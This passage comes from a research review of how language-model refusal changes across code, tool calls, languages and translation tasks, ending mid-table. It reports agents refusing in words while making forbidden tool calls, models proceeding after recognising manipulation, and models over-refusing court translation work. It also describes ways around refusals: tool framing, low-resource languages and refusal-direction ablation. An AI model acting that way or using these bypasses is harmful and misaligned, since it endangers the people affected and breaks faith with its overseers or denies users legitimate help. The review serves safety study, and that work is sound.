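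In code, a comment is the closest equivalent to a chat refusal. Unlike standard JSON, most programming languages allow comments almost anywhere, so even constrained decoding that accepts only valid code will usually leave room for a refusal, unless its rules exclude comments and free text.

These forms of refusal are harder to count than apologies. A search for stock phrases may find a comment but will miss an empty function. An empty function may also mean that the model couldn't solve the problem or left the work for the programmer. Researchers can check by asking the same model to complete harmless programs of similar length and difficulty. If it finishes those and leaves only the harmful ones empty, it is probably refusing. A model may also warn about misuse in a comment and then supply the whole malicious program, which counts as compliance.

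An error message that states the reason for refusing is clearer to the user than an empty function or a harmless substitute, which could pass for finished work. In Usman's test, Opus designed its own JSON record that worked similarly: other software could read it, and it explained why the data was missing. A model doesn't learn to produce anything like this from prose refusals, so it might recognize malicious code and still complete it because it has never learned how to decline inside a file.

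## Tool calls

Software often executes a model's tool call before anyone has read it, whereas code in a file does nothing until somebody runs it. Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests less often when they have tools, and in a few models most of the refusals disappear. Instructing the model to act explains only part of this drop, because refusals already start to fall when the tools are merely visible to it.

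### How a model makes or declines a call

A developer gives the model a specification of each tool, with its name, what it does and the information it needs. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that needs a city and a temperature unit. The specification is usually a JSON schema, and the chat template puts it into the prompt along with the user's request. The model then writes ordinary text, a structured call that names a tool and supplies the information it needs, or both. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. A model that works this way is often called an agent.

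In a chat, the refusal is the text. With tools, declining means making no call, and the text alone doesn't show whether the model declined:

| | No harmful call | Harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| The text refuses | The model has refused | The model declines in words and acts anyway |
| The text doesn't refuse | The text itself may still give harmful help | The model has complied |

A model that makes few harmful tool calls can still give harmful answers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages, the address of a relevant page and 296 harmful requests. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests. But when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

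### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measures how often a model's tool calls contradict its text. The GAP benchmark gives a model mock tools for work in one of six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asks it to do something it shouldn't, such as retrieve patients' records. Most of the harmful requests use a known technique for getting around refusals. Fixed rules determine which calls are forbidden. A run counts as a GAP case if the model makes a forbidden call but its final message refuses and reveals none of the personal data planted in the tools.

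The study tested six leading models from early 2026 and produced 17,420 data points, including 3,887 from permitted requests that served as controls. It used three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use. Even under the safety prompt, all six models produced GAP cases, with 219 in total, or about 5% of the harmful runs with that prompt.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | GAP cases, safety prompt |
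|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |

The last column can be low simply because a model rarely refuses. A more informative measure is the share of runs with a forbidden call among those whose final message was a refusal. Under the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

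The final message comes after the calls, however, so a model may have looked up the data, realized what it was and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the call is already a violation, because in a real system the query would have been sent. That is a reasonable way to count harm, but it doesn't show that the model was refusing and acting at the same time.

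Nawal and colleagues provide better evidence for that. They looked for a written refusal in the same turn as the call, which should rule out refusals prompted by reading the page. Across their seven models, 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a refusal, ranging from zero in Mistral 7B to 46.6% in Mistral Nemo. Fetching a page is milder than retrieving medical records, though, and it can have a legitimate purpose even when the request is harmful.

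The GAP scores also depend on how readily a model uses tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, and Claude's large lead disappeared. Excluding runs without calls is unfair to careful models, because it also excludes proper refusals. But avoiding tools isn't always a sign of caution. DeepSeek's share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind.

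Claude's written reasoning suggests that it often noticed the risk before acting. A keyword search labeled its reasoning in 222 of the 254 failed runs that the researchers classified as acknowledging a risk and then going ahead, though the search is crude and the researchers treat its counts as approximate. In one run, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it but decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." This example fits the hypothesis that a model can recognize harm in a frame where it doesn't refuse.

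### The same request with and without tools

Tools were available in every GAP run, so the benchmark can't show how the same model would have responded in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, make that comparison with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Their main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

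D = (refused in chat, unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3 14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289 requests, so D is 52%.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and found that, in four of the five models, the internal state just before the reply had a smaller component along that direction when tools were present. They then reset this component to its value for the same request in chat and counted how many unsafe calls became safe or disappeared.

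| Model | Refused in chat | D, without added pressure | Unsafe calls that became safe calls | Unsafe calls that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 6% | 29% |

When restoring the refusal signal changed the model's behavior, it usually stopped the model from calling a tool and seldom led it to make a safer call. Of the remaining calls, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Most of the unsafe calls persisted in every model except Gemma, so a weaker refusal signal explains only part of the failure.

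However, this experiment may not have restored the right signal. The direction again mixes harm with refusal, and removing it from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse harmful chat requests more often. If the direction were driving refusal, removing it should have made them refuse less often. A better direction might have prevented more of the calls.

Command R has the lowest D, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts for the tool versions also refer to specific tools, so the wording changed along with the tools, and some refusals might have flipped in a second chat run even without these changes. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered D from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

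*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) tests 1,040 pairs of prompts, each expressing the same harmful aim once as a direct request and once as a set of tool operations. Refusal rates were lower for the tool versions, falling from 85.2% to 45.0% in gpt-oss 20B, from 76.9% to 46.3% in DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The effect depended on the kind of harm. The models complied with more than half of the tool-framed requests involving harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most of those for hate speech. Tools may weaken refusal generally, so that only the most blatant content still triggers it. Alternatively, the models may have failed to recognize some of the harm, because fraud can be split into operations that each look like office work, whereas hate speech remains visible in the text that the tool would send. A judge model rated nearly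 all the pairs as equivalent in meaning, but requests with the same aim can differ in how obvious they make it.

The content of a request still affects whether models with tools make a call. When Nawal and colleagues kept the page address the same but asked for a harmless summary, the models fetched the page 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 8% to 90% for harmful requests. They also replaced parts of 147 harmful requests with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, and replacing the topic raised it by 8.

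### From conversation to action, step by step

Giving a model tools adds specifications to the prompt, lets the model act and usually comes with an instruction to do so. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts and rules the same and varied only whether the model had tools. The task was to transfer money with a limit of $1,000 per payment. Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules in chat, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. The study has no condition where the model can see the tools but has to answer in prose, so it can't separate the effect of seeing tools from that of using them.

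Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, add that condition, which makes theirs the most informative design so far. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and gave them to eight open models in five settings:

- conversation: no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose
- agentic framing: the same, with a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant and tells it to use tools, though it has none
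- visible tools: the tools are present and the system prompt mentions them, but the user asks for prose
- visible tools with conflicting instructions: the system prompt also says to make calls, while the user still asks for prose
- action: the tools are present, and both the system prompt and the user ask for calls

The table shows the refusal rate in each setting, averaged over three wordings of the user's instruction.

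| Model | Conversation | Agentic framing | Visible tools | Visible tools, conflicting instructions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
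| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points from conversation to action. Agentic framing alone had little effect, though refusal clearly rose in two models. Visible tools lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6.4 to 38.9 points compared with conversation, even though the user had asked for prose. If the need to produce structured output were the only cause, refusal should have stayed at its conversational level when the user asked for prose.

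Whenever tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a response as compliant only if the model called the function needed for the harmful task. The lost refusals are therefore cases where the model made the call despite the instruction to write prose. They show that visible tools can lead a model to act unprompted, but not that it writes harmful prose more readily. This method may also overstate refusal with visible tools, because a model that followed the instruction and gave harmful help in prose would not have been counted as complying.

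In the two settings without tools, a judge model decided what counted as a refusal. Harm explains only part of the high refusal rates there, because by the same definition the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks in conversation. These tasks ask for actions that a model can't carry out without tools, which may make refusals more likely. Replies that mentioned only the missing tools didn't count as refusals, but the baseline still seems high, so the evidence that refusals drop is stronger than the evidence for how much they drop.

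The last two columns use the same scoring and system prompt. Between them, refusal fell by 3 to 44 points when the user asked for tool calls instead of prose. Part of that drop comes from the model following the user's instruction about how to respond.

All these figures are for single replies. In a separate test, the researchers let the models work through the tasks over several turns and counted the runs that ended in a refusal. These rates differed from the single-reply rates by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and were neither consistently higher nor consistently lower. Llama 3.1 8B was the main exception, refusing 7.5% of tasks in a single reply and 31.6% over several turns.

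A smaller test used 250 requests to disclose somebody's private information, with the same system prompt with and without tools. With tools, refusal fell from 99.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.4% to zero in Qwen3 8B. It fell by only 8 and 11 percentage points in the two Gemma 4 models, and the drop in gpt-oss could be due to chance. Refusal can therefore carry over to tool calls much better in some models than in others.

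### How the tool description affects refusal

To find out which part of an agent's prompt makes the difference, Pan and colleagues computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, then measured how well it still separated them as they added each part. They paired 400 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed as little as possible. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

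| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added, in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON specifications with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

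The role description made almost no difference, much like agentic framing in the other study. The JSON specifications had the largest effect. Rewriting them as plain text removed most of that effect, but keeping the JSON and replacing the meaningful words with invented ones did not. A chat prompt padded to the same length still scored 0.867 to 0.916, so length isn't the main reason. The models apparently reacted more to the format of the tool descriptions than to what the tools could do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs these schemas with taking action, so they become a cue to act.

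That would be an effect of how the prompt is framed, separate from the format of the reply. It could explain why refusal fell when the prompt included tools but the user asked for prose, although Rodríguez and colleagues did not test plain-text tool specifications.

The format of the specifications also affected explicit safety judgments. Pan and colleagues had four models first judge whether an AgentHarm request was safe, and blocked the tools if the answer was no. On average, the models refused 23.8% of harmful requests without the judging step, 45.0% when the step used JSON specifications, and 70.6% when it used plain text. GPT-5.4-mini instead refused more harmful requests with JSON (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%). But it handled more requests correctly overall with plain text, so it must have refused fewer harmless ones.

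Models may also refuse less for other reasons once a tool returns results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process images as well as text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. It suggests that tool results draw the model's attention away from the original request. Repeating the request and image before the final reply partly restored refusal. Distraction by tool results can't explain the lower refusal rates in the single-reply tests, where the model had not yet received any results.

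### A higher threshold for refusing

Models with tools could refuse less often because they no longer recognize the harm, or because they recognize it but still comply. To find out, Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction for conversation and another for action, then tested each in both settings. The conversational direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.811 to 0.947 in conversation and 0.758 to 0.913 in the action setting. The action direction scored 0.732 to 0.941 in conversation. The models therefore still had information about harm when they had tools, though it was usually somewhat less clear.

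The two directions differed substantially, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting.

The models also seem to compute the harm signal partly through different neurons in the two settings. The researchers picked out the neurons that contributed relatively more to the signal in one setting than in the other, and replaced their activity with their average activity on harmless requests. In the seven models with a standard architecture, this generally weakened the signal more in the setting where those neurons had contributed relatively more. The eighth model, gpt-oss, which sends each token through only some of its components, showed no such pattern. A similar experiment with attention heads gave mixed results.

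The researchers then compared refusal rates for requests with similar harm scores. In the threshold model, if tools reduce b, the frame's push towards refusal, a request needs a higher harm score to be refused. The measurements fit this. With tools, refusal was rare at low harm scores and rose steeply at a certain score, whereas in conversation it was high at almost every score. In every model, the score at which half of requests were refused was higher with tools. Refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools among the least harmful third of requests, and the gap was smaller among the most harmful third.

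This is some of the most direct evidence for the hypothesis that models detect harm in every frame but refuse more readily in some, but it has two weaknesses. The harm direction is very similar to the refusal direction in these models, so the harm score may partly measure refusal. The models also tend to refuse harmless tasks in conversation, which makes the conversational threshold look lower than it would if they were responding only to harm.

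The wording of the instructions also differed between the settings, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could. Reasoning before acting might restore some refusals, but not reliably, since Claude often made forbidden calls in the GAP benchmark after reasoning about the risk.

The study also does not show where in training the higher threshold comes from. It could come from pretraining, from safety examples that contain only prose refusals, or from tool-use examples that nearly always end in a call. The tool-use data for Olmo 3 would fit the last explanation, since the reported reasons for declining do not include harm. Safety training in prose can still have some effect on actions. Nawal and colleagues found that training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in some of their models.

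## Translation and other work on text the user supplies

In most of the tests so far, any harmful material had to come from the model. When a user asks a model to translate, summarize or edit a document, the harmful material may already be in the document. The language of the request may also matter. Developers write most of their safety data in English, so a model might refuse a harmful request in English but fulfill it in Korean, which would mean that refusal had failed to carry over between languages. Agreeing to translate a harmful document is harder to judge, because the user already has it.

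### The same request in 14 languages

A good translation of a request changes its frame but keeps its harmful content. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They gave all the versions to three chat models and used a classifier to label whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows, for seven of the languages, the share of requests that the models didn't refuse.

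| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Refusal carries over well to German and badly to Yoruba. Some of the Yoruba replies may be useless, though, since a confused answer also counts as not refusing.

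Wang and colleagues then computed a refusal direction in each language, using the same method as Arditi and colleagues. To remove a direction r from a state x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in the other languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already refused fewer than half of the requests, compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. Adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

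These models therefore seem to have a single refusal mechanism that serves many languages, instead of a separate one for each.

### How refusal can be weaker when the direction is the same

Two languages can share a refusal direction but differ in how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along it. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3 along this direction, and harmless requests score about 1 in both English and Korean. If harmful requests score between 4 and 6 in English, the model refuses all of them. If they score between 2 and 4 in Korean, it answers about half of them. Removing the direction would still end refusal in both languages.

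Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The directions were close to parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless requests overlapped more outside English. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the models' internal states for these answered requests towards those for refused requests, the models refused nearly all of them.

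In the threshold model, this corresponds to a lower harm score s, whereas tools seem mainly to reduce b, the frame's push towards refusal. But the overlap doesn't explain everything. The researchers measured it with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and is higher when the groups are better separated. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, the groups are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama refused almost all the German requests and few of the Yoruba ones.

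Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised all four rates to at least 97%, and removing the Belarusian direction was almost as effective. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed the English rate, which rose to 5.9%.

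The Tajik direction raised the refusal rate from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. This is an exception to Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably affect refusal in any language. A likely reason the Bashkir and Tajik directions transfer less well is that the model refuses so little in those languages that the difference between harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects their subject matter. Poor machine translation could have the same effect, and Ivanova was least able to check the Bashkir translations.

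### Closing the gap between languages

The obvious remedy is to add refusal examples in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this for 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that others had modified to remove refusals, then trained them with DPO on pairs that each contained a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows average harmful compliance across the 12 languages.

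| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful compliance in every language, so much of what the models learned wasn't specific to English. In the 70B model, the remaining gap was concentrated in a few languages. After English-only training, it complied with 19.80% of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.47% after training in all 12 languages. But the multilingual set was 12 times as large, so the improvement may partly come from having more examples.

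The 8B model did slightly better with English alone, but it often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on refusals in one language at a time. After training in Latvian, it complied with 8.07% of harmful requests in Latvian and 35% in English. After training in English, it complied with 0.94% in English and 6.16% in Latvian. Training in English therefore worked slightly better than training in Latvian even on Latvian requests, while the effect of Latvian training carried over poorly to English. Whether refusal carries over to another language seems to depend heavily on how well the model already knows the training language.

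Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, tried to close the gap without examples in the weaker languages. They gave models the same requests in several languages and measured how the internal states grouped at each layer. Near the input and the output, states grouped by language. In the middle layers they grouped by meaning, so that a question about bombs in Swahili lay close to the same question in English. LASA picks the layer where grouping by meaning exceeds grouping by language the most:

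L = the layer with the largest value of S(meaning) − S(language)

S is the silhouette score for each way of grouping the states. A small classifier learns to recognize harmful requests from the states at this layer. The chat model then trains on ordinary safety data with the classifier's score as an extra input, so it learns to refuse when the score is high.

The training data covered English, Chinese and Korean. The next table shows harmful compliance, averaged over two benchmarks, for LASA and for KTO, the preference-tuning method LASA builds on. The last column covers ten languages.

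| Model and training | English | Swahili | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 12.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KTO | 0.5% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LASA | 0.5% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 6.5% | 71.0% | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, KTO | 0.0% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LASA | 0.5% | 19.0% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

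Ordinary preference tuning accounted for most of the improvement in Llama, but it barely helped Qwen in Swahili, where LASA made a large difference. The choice of layer also matters. When Yang and colleagues put the classifier at Llama's last layer, average compliance was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone.

The method can only use meaning the model has already worked out. In the Qwen 2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general ability in Swahili and then leveled off. LASA was also weaker on requests written in emoji whose meaning took several steps to infer. Models trained with it complied with 11% of those requests, compared with 4% for another preference-tuning method. Scores on general tests held up, but none of those tests measured over-refusal.

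### Refusing to translate

A request to translate a document can be in ordinary English and still give the model harmful text. Older models sometimes refused such requests inconsistently. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 translate a standard set of 997 sentences in 20 directions between English and four Slavic languages. It returned nothing 109 times, or 0.55% of the time, always for sentences on subjects such as drugs or explosives. It translated one English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but not into Czech. Since the sentence was the same, the block depended on the direction of translation, though it may have come from a separate filter instead of the model's training.

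The target language still matters in newer models. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five open models on translation and summarization, which staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court do every day. They selected 100 disturbing passages from public criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offenses, and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English.

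| Model | Refused to summarize | Refused to translate | Added a disclaimer to the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Both Llama and gpt-oss were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the target language. If refusal depended only on the content, it would not vary this way, because the passages were the same.

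These refusals show that harmful content can trigger refusal even when the task is translation. They seem to use the same mechanism as refusals in chat. When Wuhrmann and colleagues removed a refusal direction from Llama, it stopped refusing the court's passages, but it also became much more willing to fulfill harmful requests. A milder remedy, telling the model in one sentence that it was working for the court, roughly halved refusals in a sample chosen to include many of them.

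Other translation studies also report refusals. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate social media posts when told to preserve profanity. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Llama 3 refused to translate toxic comments that had to be in English for a classifier to flag them. A version finetuned for translation refused less often in every language tested.

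### Harmful text in nine harmless tasks

The model ought to help with court rulings. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a model should stop when it finds harmful material in an ordinary task. They had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 texts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. Nine chat models then performed nine tasks on each text. The newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and others, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, are much older.

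The same moderation classifier judged the outputs. The table shows the average share it labeled harmful across the nine models, and how closely those harmful outputs followed the supplied text on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Harmful outputs | Closeness to the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarization | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explanation | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Story writing | 32.5% | 4.8 |
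| Polishing | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| Extension | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Dissemination | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| Writing in a given style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Writing on the same topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

Across all tasks, the rate was 43.8% for Qwen3, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 4.3% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-5.2, had a rate of 21.7%. Qwen3's rate was 95.6% on translation alone.

Graphic violence had the highest average, with harmful outputs in 4.8 of the nine tasks. Sexual content was next at 3.5, followed by other violence at 3.4, and hate speech was lowest at 0.9.

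These numbers measure whether the output contains harmful text, not whether the model should have refused. A faithful translation of a flagged text will usually be flagged too. Translation may score worst partly because it preserves the most of the original, while a summary can leave out the most harmful details even when the model doesn't refuse. The classifier agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time.

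A smaller experiment gives better evidence about what the models recognized. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, and people judged the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94. When the researchers added an instruction to check the text for safety first, its rate of harmful translations fell to 27.7%, and the rate was below 5% for the other five models. So the models could identify the texts as harmful when told to check. Chu and colleagues infer that models usually translate such texts without recognizing that they are harmful. But the instruction also implies that the model should refuse unsafe texts, so the models may have recognized the harm without it and had no reason to refuse.

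Training data may explain why models don't refuse to work on harmful text that users supply. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public dataset of human preferences and found none that resembled a translation task. If refusal examples never involve supplied text, a model has little opportunity to learn when to refuse such work.

### How much harm the output adds

There is a good case for translating almost anything. The user already has the text and often needs it in another language for a legitimate reason, as courts, moderators and journalists do. The staff at the Swiss court can read the originals, so a draft translation only saves them time. Refusing also prevents little when other tools can translate the text. Kot and colleagues found that Google Translate translated every sentence in their test, including those that GPT-3.5 left blank.

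But some translations spread dangerous material. Weapon instructions are of little use to someone who can't read them, and a translation gives that person nearly everything the original author could. Translated propaganda reaches new readers. Chu and colleagues point to a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite Tarek Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda on charges that included translating extremist books and videos.

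The two sides disagree less about translation itself than about which texts and users they have in mind. Many criminal rulings describe graphic violence, the worst category in the nine-task study. Translating a description of an assault for a judge doesn't make anyone more able to hurt people. Treating every such translation as a failure would push developers towards the refusals that hinder the court's work.

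The relevant quantity is the added harm:

added harm = harm possible with the output − harm already possible without it

Suppose a model refuses whenever its output would add more than 5 points of harm on some scale. Writing a threatening letter adds 8, so it refuses. Translating an existing threatening letter for somebody who reads both languages adds 1, so it complies. Translating a weapons manual for somebody who can't read the original adds 9, so it refuses. Someone who tested only the two letters would see refusal disappear in translation and conclude that it is frame-bound, although the model applied one rule throughout. A model that refuses to write threats but translates anything would give the same results on both letters, so distinguishing the two models requires a case like the manual, which the second model would translate.

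None of the studies of supplied text includes this comparison. The court passages all have low added harm, so Qwen3's perfect record there could reflect good judgment or a habit of translating everything. The high rate for another Qwen3 model in the nine-task study makes the habit more likely, but that study doesn't specify who the user is or what they can already read. Even in its extension task, which asks for new material, the harmful outputs mostly repeated the supplied text.

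A fairer test would put the same harmful text in two conversations with the same user and ask for the same output in the same language. One request would ask for a translation, and the other would ask a direct question that the text answers. The user would start and end with the same material in both conversations, so the added harm would be equal. If the model refuses the question but translates the text, the task has changed its decision.

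## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse inside the model

A model that refuses a question but translates a text containing the answer may have missed the harm in the text, or may have recognised it and translated the text anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for two separate steps, one that recognises a request as harmful and a later one that turns this recognition into a refusal.

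### The end of the request and the start of the reply

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared chat models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. They chose these tokens because models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. The model has processed the whole request at both tokens, so something that matters for refusal seemed to happen between them.

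Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers needed exceptions to separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. They first located the model's internal states for two reference groups, harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it answered. Then they took plainly worded requests of the opposite kinds, harmful ones that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which reference group the model's internal states were closer to.

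| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful | Answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless | Refused |

At the end of the request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The second result is almost inevitable, because the model uses that state to predict the first word of the reply, so requests about to receive an apology should have similar states. The grouping by harm is more informative. Models often refuse harmless requests because they sound alarming, so a signal that only tracked alarming words would probably have grouped those requests with the harmful ones.

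The harm signal was also local. A blog post on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that none of the neighboring tokens showed the same grouping by harm.

Some prompts designed to get around refusal lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that classifies prompts by the model's own harm signal. In Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Finetuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. The study of 138 finetuned models, described earlier, found a similar split between recognising harm and refusing after harmless finetuning.

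### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harm direction from the states at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the model's internal state made it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't show from refusals alone that the two directions represent different things.

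The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. They described a user's request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a request about baking a cake and one about making a bomb:

| Request | Unmodified answer | After changing the harm signal | After adding the refusal direction |
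|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | "No" | "Certainly" (signal raised) | "No" |
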